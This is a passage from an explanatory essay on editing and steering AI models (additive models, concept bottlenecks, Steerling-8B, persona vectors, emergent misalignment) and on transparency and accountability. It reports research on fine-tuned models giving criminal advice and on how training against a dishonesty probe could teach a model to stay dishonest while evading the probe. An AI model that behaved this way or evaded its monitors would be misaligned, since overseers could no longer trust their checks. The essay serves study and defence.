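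Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model with extra terms for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. This model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* argues that the old neural networks had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method hadn't produced rules about them. The readable model was therefore more useful for finding faults than for repairing them, since the researchers could also have repaired a known fault in a neural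 network.

### How an edit can come undone

Editing one term is easy, but the next round of training may undo the edit. An invented example has 1,000 patients and a model with only two inputs, asthma and wheezing. For simplicity, this model adds percentage points, whereas the real one adds log odds.

| Patients | Death rate in the data | Asthma term edited | Asthma input dropped, model refitted | Edit kept, rest of the model refitted |
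|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with asthma who wheeze | 5% | 15% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| 20 with asthma who don't wheeze | 5% | 15% | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| 20 who wheeze but don't have asthma | 11% | 11% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 880 with neither | 11% | 11% | 10.9% | 10.8% |

The first model fits the data exactly, so its asthma term lowers the risk by 6 points and its wheezing term is zero. A doctor redraws the asthma term to raise the risk by 4 points instead. The model now predicts 15% for patients with asthma, and its other predictions stay the same.

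Suppose the hospital later drops the asthma input and refits the model. Because 80 of the 100 wheezing patients have asthma, the new model learns that wheezing lowers the risk, and it predicts a risk of 6.2% for all 100. Most patients with asthma therefore get a low predicted risk again.

If the doctor's edit is kept and the rest of the model is refitted, the wheezing term shifts to cancel the edit, because patients with asthma still rarely die in the data. The model then predicts a 7% risk of death for most patients with asthma, and only 3% for people who wheeze without having asthma, although 11% of the latter group died. Caruana and colleagues warn that terms can change in this way when someone adds or removes inputs and retrains the model. An edit therefore needs to come after the last round of training, or the data need to change as well.

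### Knowing which edit is right

The doctor's 15% was a guess. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but neither the model nor the data shows by how much. That depends on what would happen to patients with asthma without intensive care, and very few of those in the hospitals' data had gone without it.

Other terms, such as age, raise the same problem. The predicted risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. The graph is equally easy to edit whether the second jump is real or accidental. Smoothing out a real jump would hide a danger to older patients, and leaving an accidental one would misstate their risk.

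These choices also depend on doctors reading the graphs correctly. *An Evaluation of the Doctor Interpretability of GA2Ms* criticizes researchers for calling such models intelligible without testing this on people, and calls that lack of testing unacceptable for models used in a clinic.

### Correcting a concept

Additive models need inputs that mean something individually, as age and asthma do, but a single pixel or token usually means very little. Concept bottleneck models avoid this difficulty by predicting named concepts first and then working out the answer from the concepts alone:

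$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is a list of concept values and $y$ is the answer. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, but a person can then correct a concept value for a single input without changing any weights.

Suppose the lender adds a network that estimates applicants' income and debt from their payslips and bank statements, and feeds these two concepts into the loan network. If the first network gets Ben's debt wrong, a loan officer who checks the statement can replace the figure, and the loan network will score him correctly. Such corrections only fix errors caused by wrong concepts. If wrong concepts cause eight of every ten bad decisions, perfect correction could prevent those eight, but not the two caused by the scoring rule. Someone must also check the concepts for each applicant.

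A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Leakage happens because training rewards accurate answers, and a concept value can hold more than a yes or no.

In the lender's case, people in some postcodes might repay less often. If the lender trains both networks together, the reader may learn to overstate debt slightly in those postcodes. An applicant there who earns 50,000 and owes 30,000 should score 1 and get a loan. If the reader reports the debt as 32,000, the score falls to −0.6 and the lender refuses. An explanation that cites the applicant's debt describes the calculation correctly, but the real reason for the refusal is the postcode. Correcting the debt to 30,000 removes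 the postcode's influence. The lender may want this, but it can make the predictions of repayment less accurate.

One remedy is to train the concept predictor separately, so that the final answer can't influence it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives more general requirements for such models. The model must use each concept as the person does, which the postcode example violates. The concepts must also fully determine the answer, so that a person who edits them can change everything that drives the model's behaviour. For instance, a model that recognises an apple as small and round should not change its answer when only the background changes. Barbiero and colleagues report language models that meet these requirements and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes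 from poor design. Experience with a larger model suggests that the trade-off is harder to avoid.

### Steerling

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. They split a sample of documents into short chunks, tagged the chunks with a language model, and merged about 500 million tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole collection with these concepts.

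Steerling processes text through ordinary layers, but splits the final activations $h$ into three parts before it chooses a token:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model forms for itself. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two miss. If $W_y$ is the row of output weights for token $y$, the token's score is

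$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

This sum is exact, so anyone can calculate how much a concept contributed to a token. After the second stage of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the contributions, measured by size, though the unnamed ones have no human labels. In a test on a smaller model, removing $\varepsilon$ raised this share to 100% by definition, but it hurt performance so much that the team kept $\varepsilon$. Steerling therefore doesn't meet Barbiero and colleagues' condition that the concepts fully determine the answer.

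Madsen and colleagues' model was not easy to steer after the first stage of training, although they had expected its built-in concept directions to make it so. They tested 72 concepts on unrelated prompts, grading replies from 0 to 2 each for the presence of the concept and for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
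| First stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First stage, prompted with the concept | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First stage, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The exact sum describes only the last step, but Steerling's steering method adds a concept's direction to activations in earlier layers. The first stage of training had not prepared those layers for such additions.

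In the second stage, the team therefore added four short periods of steering practice, in which they injected a concept and trained the model to activate it and to produce words associated with it. In a trial, the overall steering score was 1.189 with this practice and 1.088 without it, while scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The finished second-stage model's steering score came close to the prompting score from the first stage. The gap was much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues found between prompting and sparse autoencoder features, although the tests differed.

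The exact sum did help the team fix a side effect. To suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing", they first subtracted its contribution to every token's score. This lowered the scores of words about publishing, but raised the scores of words to which the concept contributed negatively, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fixed this by subtracting only the positive contributions. Someone steering an ordinary model might notice the same side effect without knowing its cause.

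Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction training, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 48.2% for the older Llama 2 7B. After instruction training, on a partly different set of tests, it averaged 33.6%, while Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%. Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive, partly because the rival models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The differences in computing power and training data make it hard to tell from these scores how much interpretability hurt performance. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, which adds about 4% to the number of weights, and found that it imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. These results are encouraging, but Steerling also needs labelling that ordinary models don't.

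### Persona vectors

Most developers start with a network that has no named parts, but they can still use what they find inside it to guide its training. Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an automated procedure that finds them from a written description of the trait. The procedure computes a difference of means and chooses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs or use it during training.

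The training method, called preventative steering, counterintuitively has developers add the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a model's trait score is 1, and some new training data fit best at a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model scores 5. If developers add 4 along the vector during training, the model already scores 5, so training doesn't change the weights in that direction. When the developers then remove the vector, the score returns to 1. If they add 6 instead, the score starts at 7, training changes the weights to bring it down to 5, and removing the vector leaves it at −1.

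*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B. The training data was 1,000 facts from after the model's original training, each reworded as 20 short conversations. Training a model to state facts it didn't know is much like training it to make things up, so it can make the model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering and subtracting the vector after fine-tuning both brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction. Even with preventative steering, the model lost about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned.

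Chen and Arditi also tried the method on harmless medical data. The model's sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their usual levels to about zero, as we would expect if developers add more of the vector than the data require. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the vector also affected other traits.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such effects in three models. They fine-tuned each on data that promoted hallucination or sycophancy, and then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data made all three models much more compliant than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data did. Preventative steering reversed much of this:

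| Model, trained on hallucination data | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This side effect is welcome, but it was larger than the intended effect. Even with the strongest steering, the models' hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. On Llama, the sycophancy vector raised the success of one set of attacks from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered compliance with another set of unsafe requests. On the larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with that second set from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Knowledge and coherence scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in refusal.

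The weak effect on hallucination may be related to the choice of layers. Tang and colleagues added the vector in one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it in every layer. The training data also differed, so the two results don't isolate the effect of layer choice.

Developers may be able to limit an unwanted trait without using an internal vector. In inoculation prompting, they request the trait in the training prompts so that the model learns to show it only when asked. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering in four fine-tuning settings and found that each had practical advantages.

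### Features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a harmful change in a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found it in GPT-4o after training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

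Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause. They ran models on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making too many replies incoherent. The strongest was a feature for a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the misalignment showed in a sample of their answers.

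This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found a simpler way to repair a model misaligned by training on insecure code. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment, and even examples unrelated to alignment could work. Developers could have made this repair without knowing about the toxic persona, although the feature might have helped them notice that the model needed it.

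In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. Steering an aligned Gemma 3 27B with a single feature raised the rate to 62%, and suppressing another feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 9B brought its rate close to 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

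Finding the right features still required a lot of testing. Most of the features with the largest changes in activity had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of the change didn't predict how well a feature would steer the model. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 plausible features per model by reading their labels, and only a fifth of these could cause misalignment. The best feature for causing misalignment was not always good at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, it did not consistently repair misaligned models across the three subjects.

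The researchers also tested whether the features could be used to identify training data to avoid. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The search therefore found text related to the features but didn't identify what makes training data harmful. The documents may still have helped form the features during the models' original training, which fine-tuning can't test.

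### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an unwanted direction in the opposite way to preventative steering. Developers remove the direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can't learn to rely on it. If $w$ has length 1, each set of activations becomes

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This stops later layers from receiving information along $w$, and it stops training from getting a signal to change earlier layers in that direction. Experiments on two models separated these effects. In one model, blocking only the information reduced misalignment almost as well as the full method. In the other, that didn't help at all, but blocking only the training signal recovered most of the benefit. So the same intervention on the same kind of problem can work for different reasons in different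 models, and nobody has yet explained which effect will dominate.

The method depends on the model having a better way to learn the task than by using the unwanted trait. A model without access to a malicious persona can still learn to give bad car advice, because doing so doesn't require general malice. If the task itself required the trait, the model would either learn the task badly or represent the trait in some other direction.

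### When training spoils the measurement

The main objection to training on internal measurements is that the model may learn to evade the measurement. For example, a developer could train a probe to detect dishonesty and reward the model for keeping the probe's reading low. The model might become honest, or it might remain dishonest in a way the probe can't detect. In the second case, the developer would have lost a useful detector and might believe the problem was solved.

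A model with two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, illustrates when penalising a probe's reading is likely to make the probe inaccurate. Suppose the model's dishonesty is $a_1 + a_2$, but the probe reads only $a_1$. The model starts at (4, 0), and the training data reward a dishonesty of 4. If the developer penalises the probe's reading, training can avoid the penalty and keep the reward by moving the model to (0, 4). The probe then reads zero, though the model is as dishonest as before. If the data don't reward dishonesty, the penalty can lower $a_1$ without any pressure to raise $a_2$, and the probe stays accurate.

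Preventative steering avoids some of this pressure because it doesn't reward a low reading. Suppose a model starts at (0, 0) and the developer adds 4 to $a_1$ during training. The model then already fits the data, so neither activation needs to change. If the developer adds only 2, training has to supply the other 2 and may divide it equally between the activations, moving the model to (1, 1). After the developer removes the vector, the model has a dishonesty of 2 but the probe reads 1. A probe can therefore become less accurate under preventative steering too, especially if the vector is too weak or covers only part of the trait.

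Steerling provides some evidence on how such measurements change when they are part of training. Its training objective penalises both errors in detecting named concepts and overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Overlap rose sharply late in the first of the three main training stages, fell to 1.546 in the second and reached its highest value, 2.863, after instruction training. Detection error was 0.002 after each stage, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the changes in overlap.

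Madsen and colleagues attribute the first rise to a training schedule that hid too much of the text and relied less and less on the correct concept labels, so we shouldn't read this as a model evading its monitors. They also tracked whether each concept's direction promoted words that matched its name, which they did not train for directly. That score improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.81 out of 5, so the concepts remained recognisable even though they became less separate.

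Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measurements out of training. If scores improve on a probe used in training but not on a separate probe or behavioural test, developers have reason to suspect the first probe. Wang and colleagues propose using internal features as an early warning, which leaves them outside the training objective. The separate test still has to cover the behaviour that matters, and it loses its independence if developers keep choosing models by their scores on it. A stronger reply to the objection is that all training carries this risk. A model trained on human ratings can learn to please the raters, so refusing to train on internal measurements doesn't remove the problem, although it keeps those measurements available as a check on the ratings.

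### Conditions that the successes share

An edit is most predictable when no later part of the model can alter its effect. Each term of an additive model goes directly into the sum, and so do Steerling's concepts at its last step. Ordinary networks have many later layers, and including the intervention in training helped there. Steerling responded better to steering after training that included steering, and preventative steering preserved more of the new facts than subtracting the vector after training.

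Researchers also tested the effects of steering before relying on a feature or a layer. Wang and colleagues chose features this way, and the procedure for persona vectors uses the same test to select the layer.

Someone also had to know the desired result from a source outside the model. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, and a bank statement can show how much Ben owes. For a trait such as sycophancy, developers have only a written description and a grader's judgement of which replies fit it. If the description counts politeness as sycophancy, using a vector built from it to reduce sycophancy may make the model rude, even if the steering works well.

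## What critics say transparency cannot do for accountability

A doctor who redraws the asthma term, or a developer who adds a persona vector during training, controls the model. Most people affected by a model have no such control, so an explanation helps them only if it makes the model's operators accountable to them.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, wrote the best-known criticism of the idea that transparency produces accountability. *Seeing without knowing* (online 2016, print 2018) describes most calls for transparency as assuming that observing a system gives people insight, which lets them judge whether it works as intended and then govern it and get it changed. Ananny and Crawford call this the transparency ideal and list ten limits to it.

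The ideal of transparency is much older than computers. A Swedish law of 1766 gave publishers a right to see government records. In the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham defended buildings designed for inspection, arguing that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Authorities also used visibility to dominate people. Eighteenth-century New York required enslaved people to carry lamps if they went out after dark without a white person. In 1913 the American lawyer Louis Brandeis wrote that sunlight was said to be the best of disinfectants. The United States passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 and also required nutrition labels and environmental impact reports. By 2015, when the legal scholar Frank Pasquale published *The Black Box Society*, campaigners wanted similar openness about algorithms.

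### Power and harm

Exposure often works through shame, which has little effect on people who lose nothing by it. The only lender in a town, for example, could publish its cutoff and never have to change it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Brokers have so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because information often cannot be traced to its source once it has entered their market. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may only become more cynical.

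Transparency can also harm people who depend on secrecy. The organisers of the Underground Railroad, who helped people escape from slavery in the United States, could not have worked openly. Companies make a similar argument when they say disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let customers game their systems.

Transparency also burdens individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do about it. This assumes they have the time and skill, and can compare one system with another. Ananny and Crawford call the underlying idea that well-informed people choose freely in a market "a persistent fiction".

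### Disclosures that tell people little

An organisation can obey a demand for its records by printing all of them, leaving somebody to search hundreds of reams of paper for the incriminating page. It can also bury important information by accident. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from food labelling. After a new American rule required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. A shopper with an allergy then has fewer products to choose from, and can't tell which of the products listing sesame are really dangerous.

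Ananny and Crawford also object to treating openness and secrecy as the only two options. WikiLeaks released its whole database of Afghan war records, and redacted some of it only because its press partners insisted. Edward Snowden gave surveillance documents to journalists he trusted and let them decide what the public needed to see. Classifying the documents as either secret or open does not capture the difference between these disclosures.

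Professions limit transparency by controlling who may see and judge their work. Experts can also make a show of openness to strengthen their authority. Tobacco companies used public data to keep producing other explanations for the harm their products did. Ananny and Crawford found little good evidence that disclosure reliably creates trust. People who hold information may also distrust those who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci withheld the details of a submarine because he expected people to use it for murder.

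### Seeing a system change and experimenting with it

The remaining limits are on what people can learn from access to a system. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem was. Systems also change over time, so even someone who had the code, the training data and the test data would know only how a system worked at one moment.

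Seeing a system's parts is also different from understanding how it behaves. Ananny and Crawford draw on research in education, where designers of children's construction kits deliberately hide some mechanisms and let children move others, because people learn about complex systems by interacting with them. Ananny and Crawford therefore distinguish the power to see a system change from the power to experiment with changing it.

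Suppose the lender publishes the loan network's weights every month, and one month Ben works out from them that the debt cutoff has risen to 75% of income. He still doesn't qualify, because his recorded debt is 80% of his income. The network is small enough for him to experiment on a copy, and he finds that changing one weight would raise the cutoff to about 83% and get him a loan.

But Ben can't find out what would happen if the lender actually used that weight. That depends on whether people who owe between 75% and 83% of their income would repay their loans, and only the lender can test this, by lending to them. If the lender tells Ben that a looser cutoff would be ruinous, he can't check, even though he knows every weight and has seen every change.

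Ananny and Crawford also ask who decides which changes count. The lender might announce every new weight but not a redesigned application form, because it considers the form paperwork. Yet a confusing box for debts on that form could affect more applicants than a new weight.

### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford want people to look across a whole system, including its institutions and human practices as well as its code and data, rather than inside one part of it. If a clerk mistyped Ben's debt, nobody could discover the mistake from the model's weights. Someone who looked across the system could find the clerk, the form, the manager who decided the entries didn't need checking, and the loan officer who can reopen the file.

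*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes a program that Amazon built to screen job applicants. Amazon trained it on past hiring data that reflected a bias against women, and the program disadvantaged women too. Cofone and Strandburg point out that automation had moved human discretion to the people who chose the data and designed the system, rather than removing it.

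Ananny and Crawford turn each limit of transparency into a question for anyone who wants to hold a system accountable. If exposure shames nobody, we should ask who has the power to ignore it. If oversight falls to individuals, we should ask whether they have the skills, motives and allies for it. If people with full access can't explain a system's failures, we should ask whether anyone should use the system, or build it at all. The last question is especially useful because developers then have to justify a system they don't understand, and outsiders don't have to prove that it is faulty.

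These are good questions, but they aren't a procedure. Ananny and Crawford call their alternative a sketch, and they don't specify who must answer the questions or what happens if nobody does. Looking across a system can also make responsibility less clear. If a clerk, a manager and a software supplier all contributed to an error, each can blame the others, but Ben still needs one of them to have a duty to correct it.

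Their theory of truth is more contestable. They think the transparency ideal rests on the idea that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact, so observers get closer to the truth by collecting more facts. They prefer the view of pragmatist philosophers, who look for truth in relations and in what works in practice, and they say people reach knowledge by settling controversies. They acknowledge that critics accuse pragmatism of relativism.

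Ben would have reason to side with those critics, because people with little power need a standard of truth that doesn't depend on who wins an argument. The clerk's figure is wrong because Ben owes 20,000, and it would still be wrong if the lender won and everyone stopped disputing it.

The ten limits don't depend on this theory. Someone who believes that truth is correspondence to fact can accept that disclosures may be too long to read and that powerful companies can ignore exposure. How a clerk, a form and a network affect one another is also a matter of fact. The theory is needed only for the stronger claim that we can't discover what a system really is by looking inside it. The loan network is at least a partial counterexample to this claim because its weights determine the cutoff, although they don't show what the cutoff does to the people it excludes.

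### A critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine what has been disclosed. Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The government made it open-source so anyone could inspect it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, but they felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results, apparently because the model was open.

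An expert audience may not be critical either. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well qualified because it used the same kind of simulation. Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made the office unlikely to question whether such simulations were suitable. One of Pensim2's developers told an interviewer that he had no idea how some of its parameters had been derived.

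This evidence comes from interviews and observation in eight cases. For the 2050 Calculator, it is the developers' impression rather than a measurement, and nobody compared the Calculator with a similar model that the government had kept closed. Later experience with algorithm registers, public databases of the algorithms governments use, gives the argument more support.

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first algorithm registers in 2020, and 69 were active worldwide by 2024. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on them. Earlier critics had found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an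 assessment of fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaigners said the information was of limited use to them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) concludes that registers can't provide meaningful accountability until it is clear who will use them, what those people need to know and what the disclosure should achieve.

Nieuwenhuizen also found a benefit that doesn't follow from Kemper and Kolkman's argument. Filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. Disclosure can therefore improve conduct even when few outsiders read the result. Bentham expected something similar, though the effect may last only as long as officials think somebody might be watching.

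Sometimes the people who need transparency create it themselves. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes how this happened on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The site gave workers no way to share what they knew about the clients who commissioned tasks. People outside Amazon built a tool called Turkopticon that exposed clients' bad behaviour, and workers used it to find better jobs and to act together. The paper calls transparency meaningful if it relates to people's lives, if they can act on it and if it is technically possible to produce. Turkopticon seems to meet all three conditions, although it revealed nothing about how Amazon's software worked.

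### Disclosure rules that changed conduct

There is good evidence that disclosure can work, although the critics' examples are mostly failures. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, OSHA did this for any violation with a fine of at least $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Johnson (*Regulation by Shaming*, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment, since employers with fines just above and just below it had probably behaved similarly.

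After a press release about one workplace, other workplaces complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson found evidence that employers acted to avoid costly responses from their workers. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association warns that press releases may have less effect as unions and local newspapers decline.

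Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, found something similar in fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas that produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From about 2010, American states began to require companies to disclose the location, operator and chemicals used for each new well. Because the states did this at different times, the researchers could compare rivers and streams near fracking with others nearby, before and after each rule took effect. They had data on more than 154,000 wells in 16 states.

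Concentrations of four salts associated with fracking fell by 9% to 14%, although the change was not statistically clear for one of them. Concentrations did not fall significantly in areas that had only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. Companies also had fewer spills. Most of the improvement came from cleaner practices rather than less drilling.

The improvement was larger in counties with a local newspaper or an environmental group. After the rules took effect, local news coverage increased, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Counties with newspapers may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall fall in pollution. But together with Johnson's result, it suggests that disclosure works best when it reaches people who can penalize bad conduct.

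The press releases in one study named an employer and a violation, and the fracking disclosures in the other named an operator, a place and a list of chemicals. Workers and neighbours could act on these facts without much technical knowledge. Neither study concerns algorithms, and neither kind of disclosure explained how a complex system worked. An account of a neural network's activations would be harder for workers and neighbours to use.

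### Which disclosures accountability needs

Defenders of transparency can accept that it has limits. Cofone and Strandburg cite a reply by Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithmic accountability, that problems such as gaming, privacy and cost should be understood "less as undermining the premise of transparency than as moderators" to consider when designing a disclosure rule. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary, though they describe looking inside a system as sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often accountability requires looking inside.

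Cofone and Strandburg begin their own defence with the motives for secrecy. They treat companies and public bodies as agents of the public when these bodies make important decisions about people. Such agents save money by using a crude system, while its errors harm other people, so they have a reason to hide how crude it is. When these agents say disclosure would help applicants cheat, they may be protecting themselves.

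Cofone and Strandburg argue that cheating is a serious risk only when four conditions hold: the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to judge, applicants can change the characteristics it uses, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the change improves their result without making them more deserving. If a lender published its debt cutoff, an applicant who paid off some debt to get below it would be a safer borrower, so this would not be cheating. Moving a debt into a cousin's name for a week would be cheating, but the lender could prevent it by checking older records, without hiding the cutoff.

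Cofone and Strandburg would start by requiring decision-makers to disclose their error rates for different groups. Suppose that in one district a lender refuses 10% of the applicants who would have repaid, and in another it refuses 30%. Publishing these rates would not reveal any weights or help anyone cheat. A gap this large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut by justifying the gap.

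A lender can only estimate its errors, because it doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that anyone can still count how many people in each group get loans. They add that a decision-maker who can't even estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard.

Cofone and Strandburg answer the false choice between secrecy and openness well by asking what to disclose, to whom and when. Their argument also suggests that accountability always needs some information but may not need an account of a system's inner workings. On power, however, they assume the step that critics doubt most, that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, though they acknowledge that ensuring this is a complex problem of its own.

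Shen and colleagues note that advocates often present rules on AI training data as nutrition labels for AI, but enforcement of real nutrition labels has been weak. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

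Rules for AI can also require the wrong information. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel learns almost nothing from such a summary. She needs a way to ask about her book and get a yes or no, which no current rule provides. Shen and colleagues regard disclosure as, for many purposes, a necessary first step that protects nobody without further action.

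They also find that developers may have good reason not to comply. Breaching the EU AI Act's transparency provisions can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. But a developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit.

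## Can people correct or contest a model they can see into?

Even a clear and honest disclosure helps only people who can act on it. A loan officer who uses the lender's model can overrule it on a single application. An auditor can report a fault to the lender or a regulator. Ben, whose application the model rejected, can only ask someone to look at his file again. Researchers have tested what users and auditors do when they can see inside a model. What people in Ben's position can do depends largely on the law.

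### Users who can see how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments with users. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a model that multiplies facts about an apartment by fixed weights and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. In both the two-fact and eight-fact models, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price.

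After some practice, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, then saw its prediction and made their own estimate. Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The last had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-fact black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

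Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
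| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

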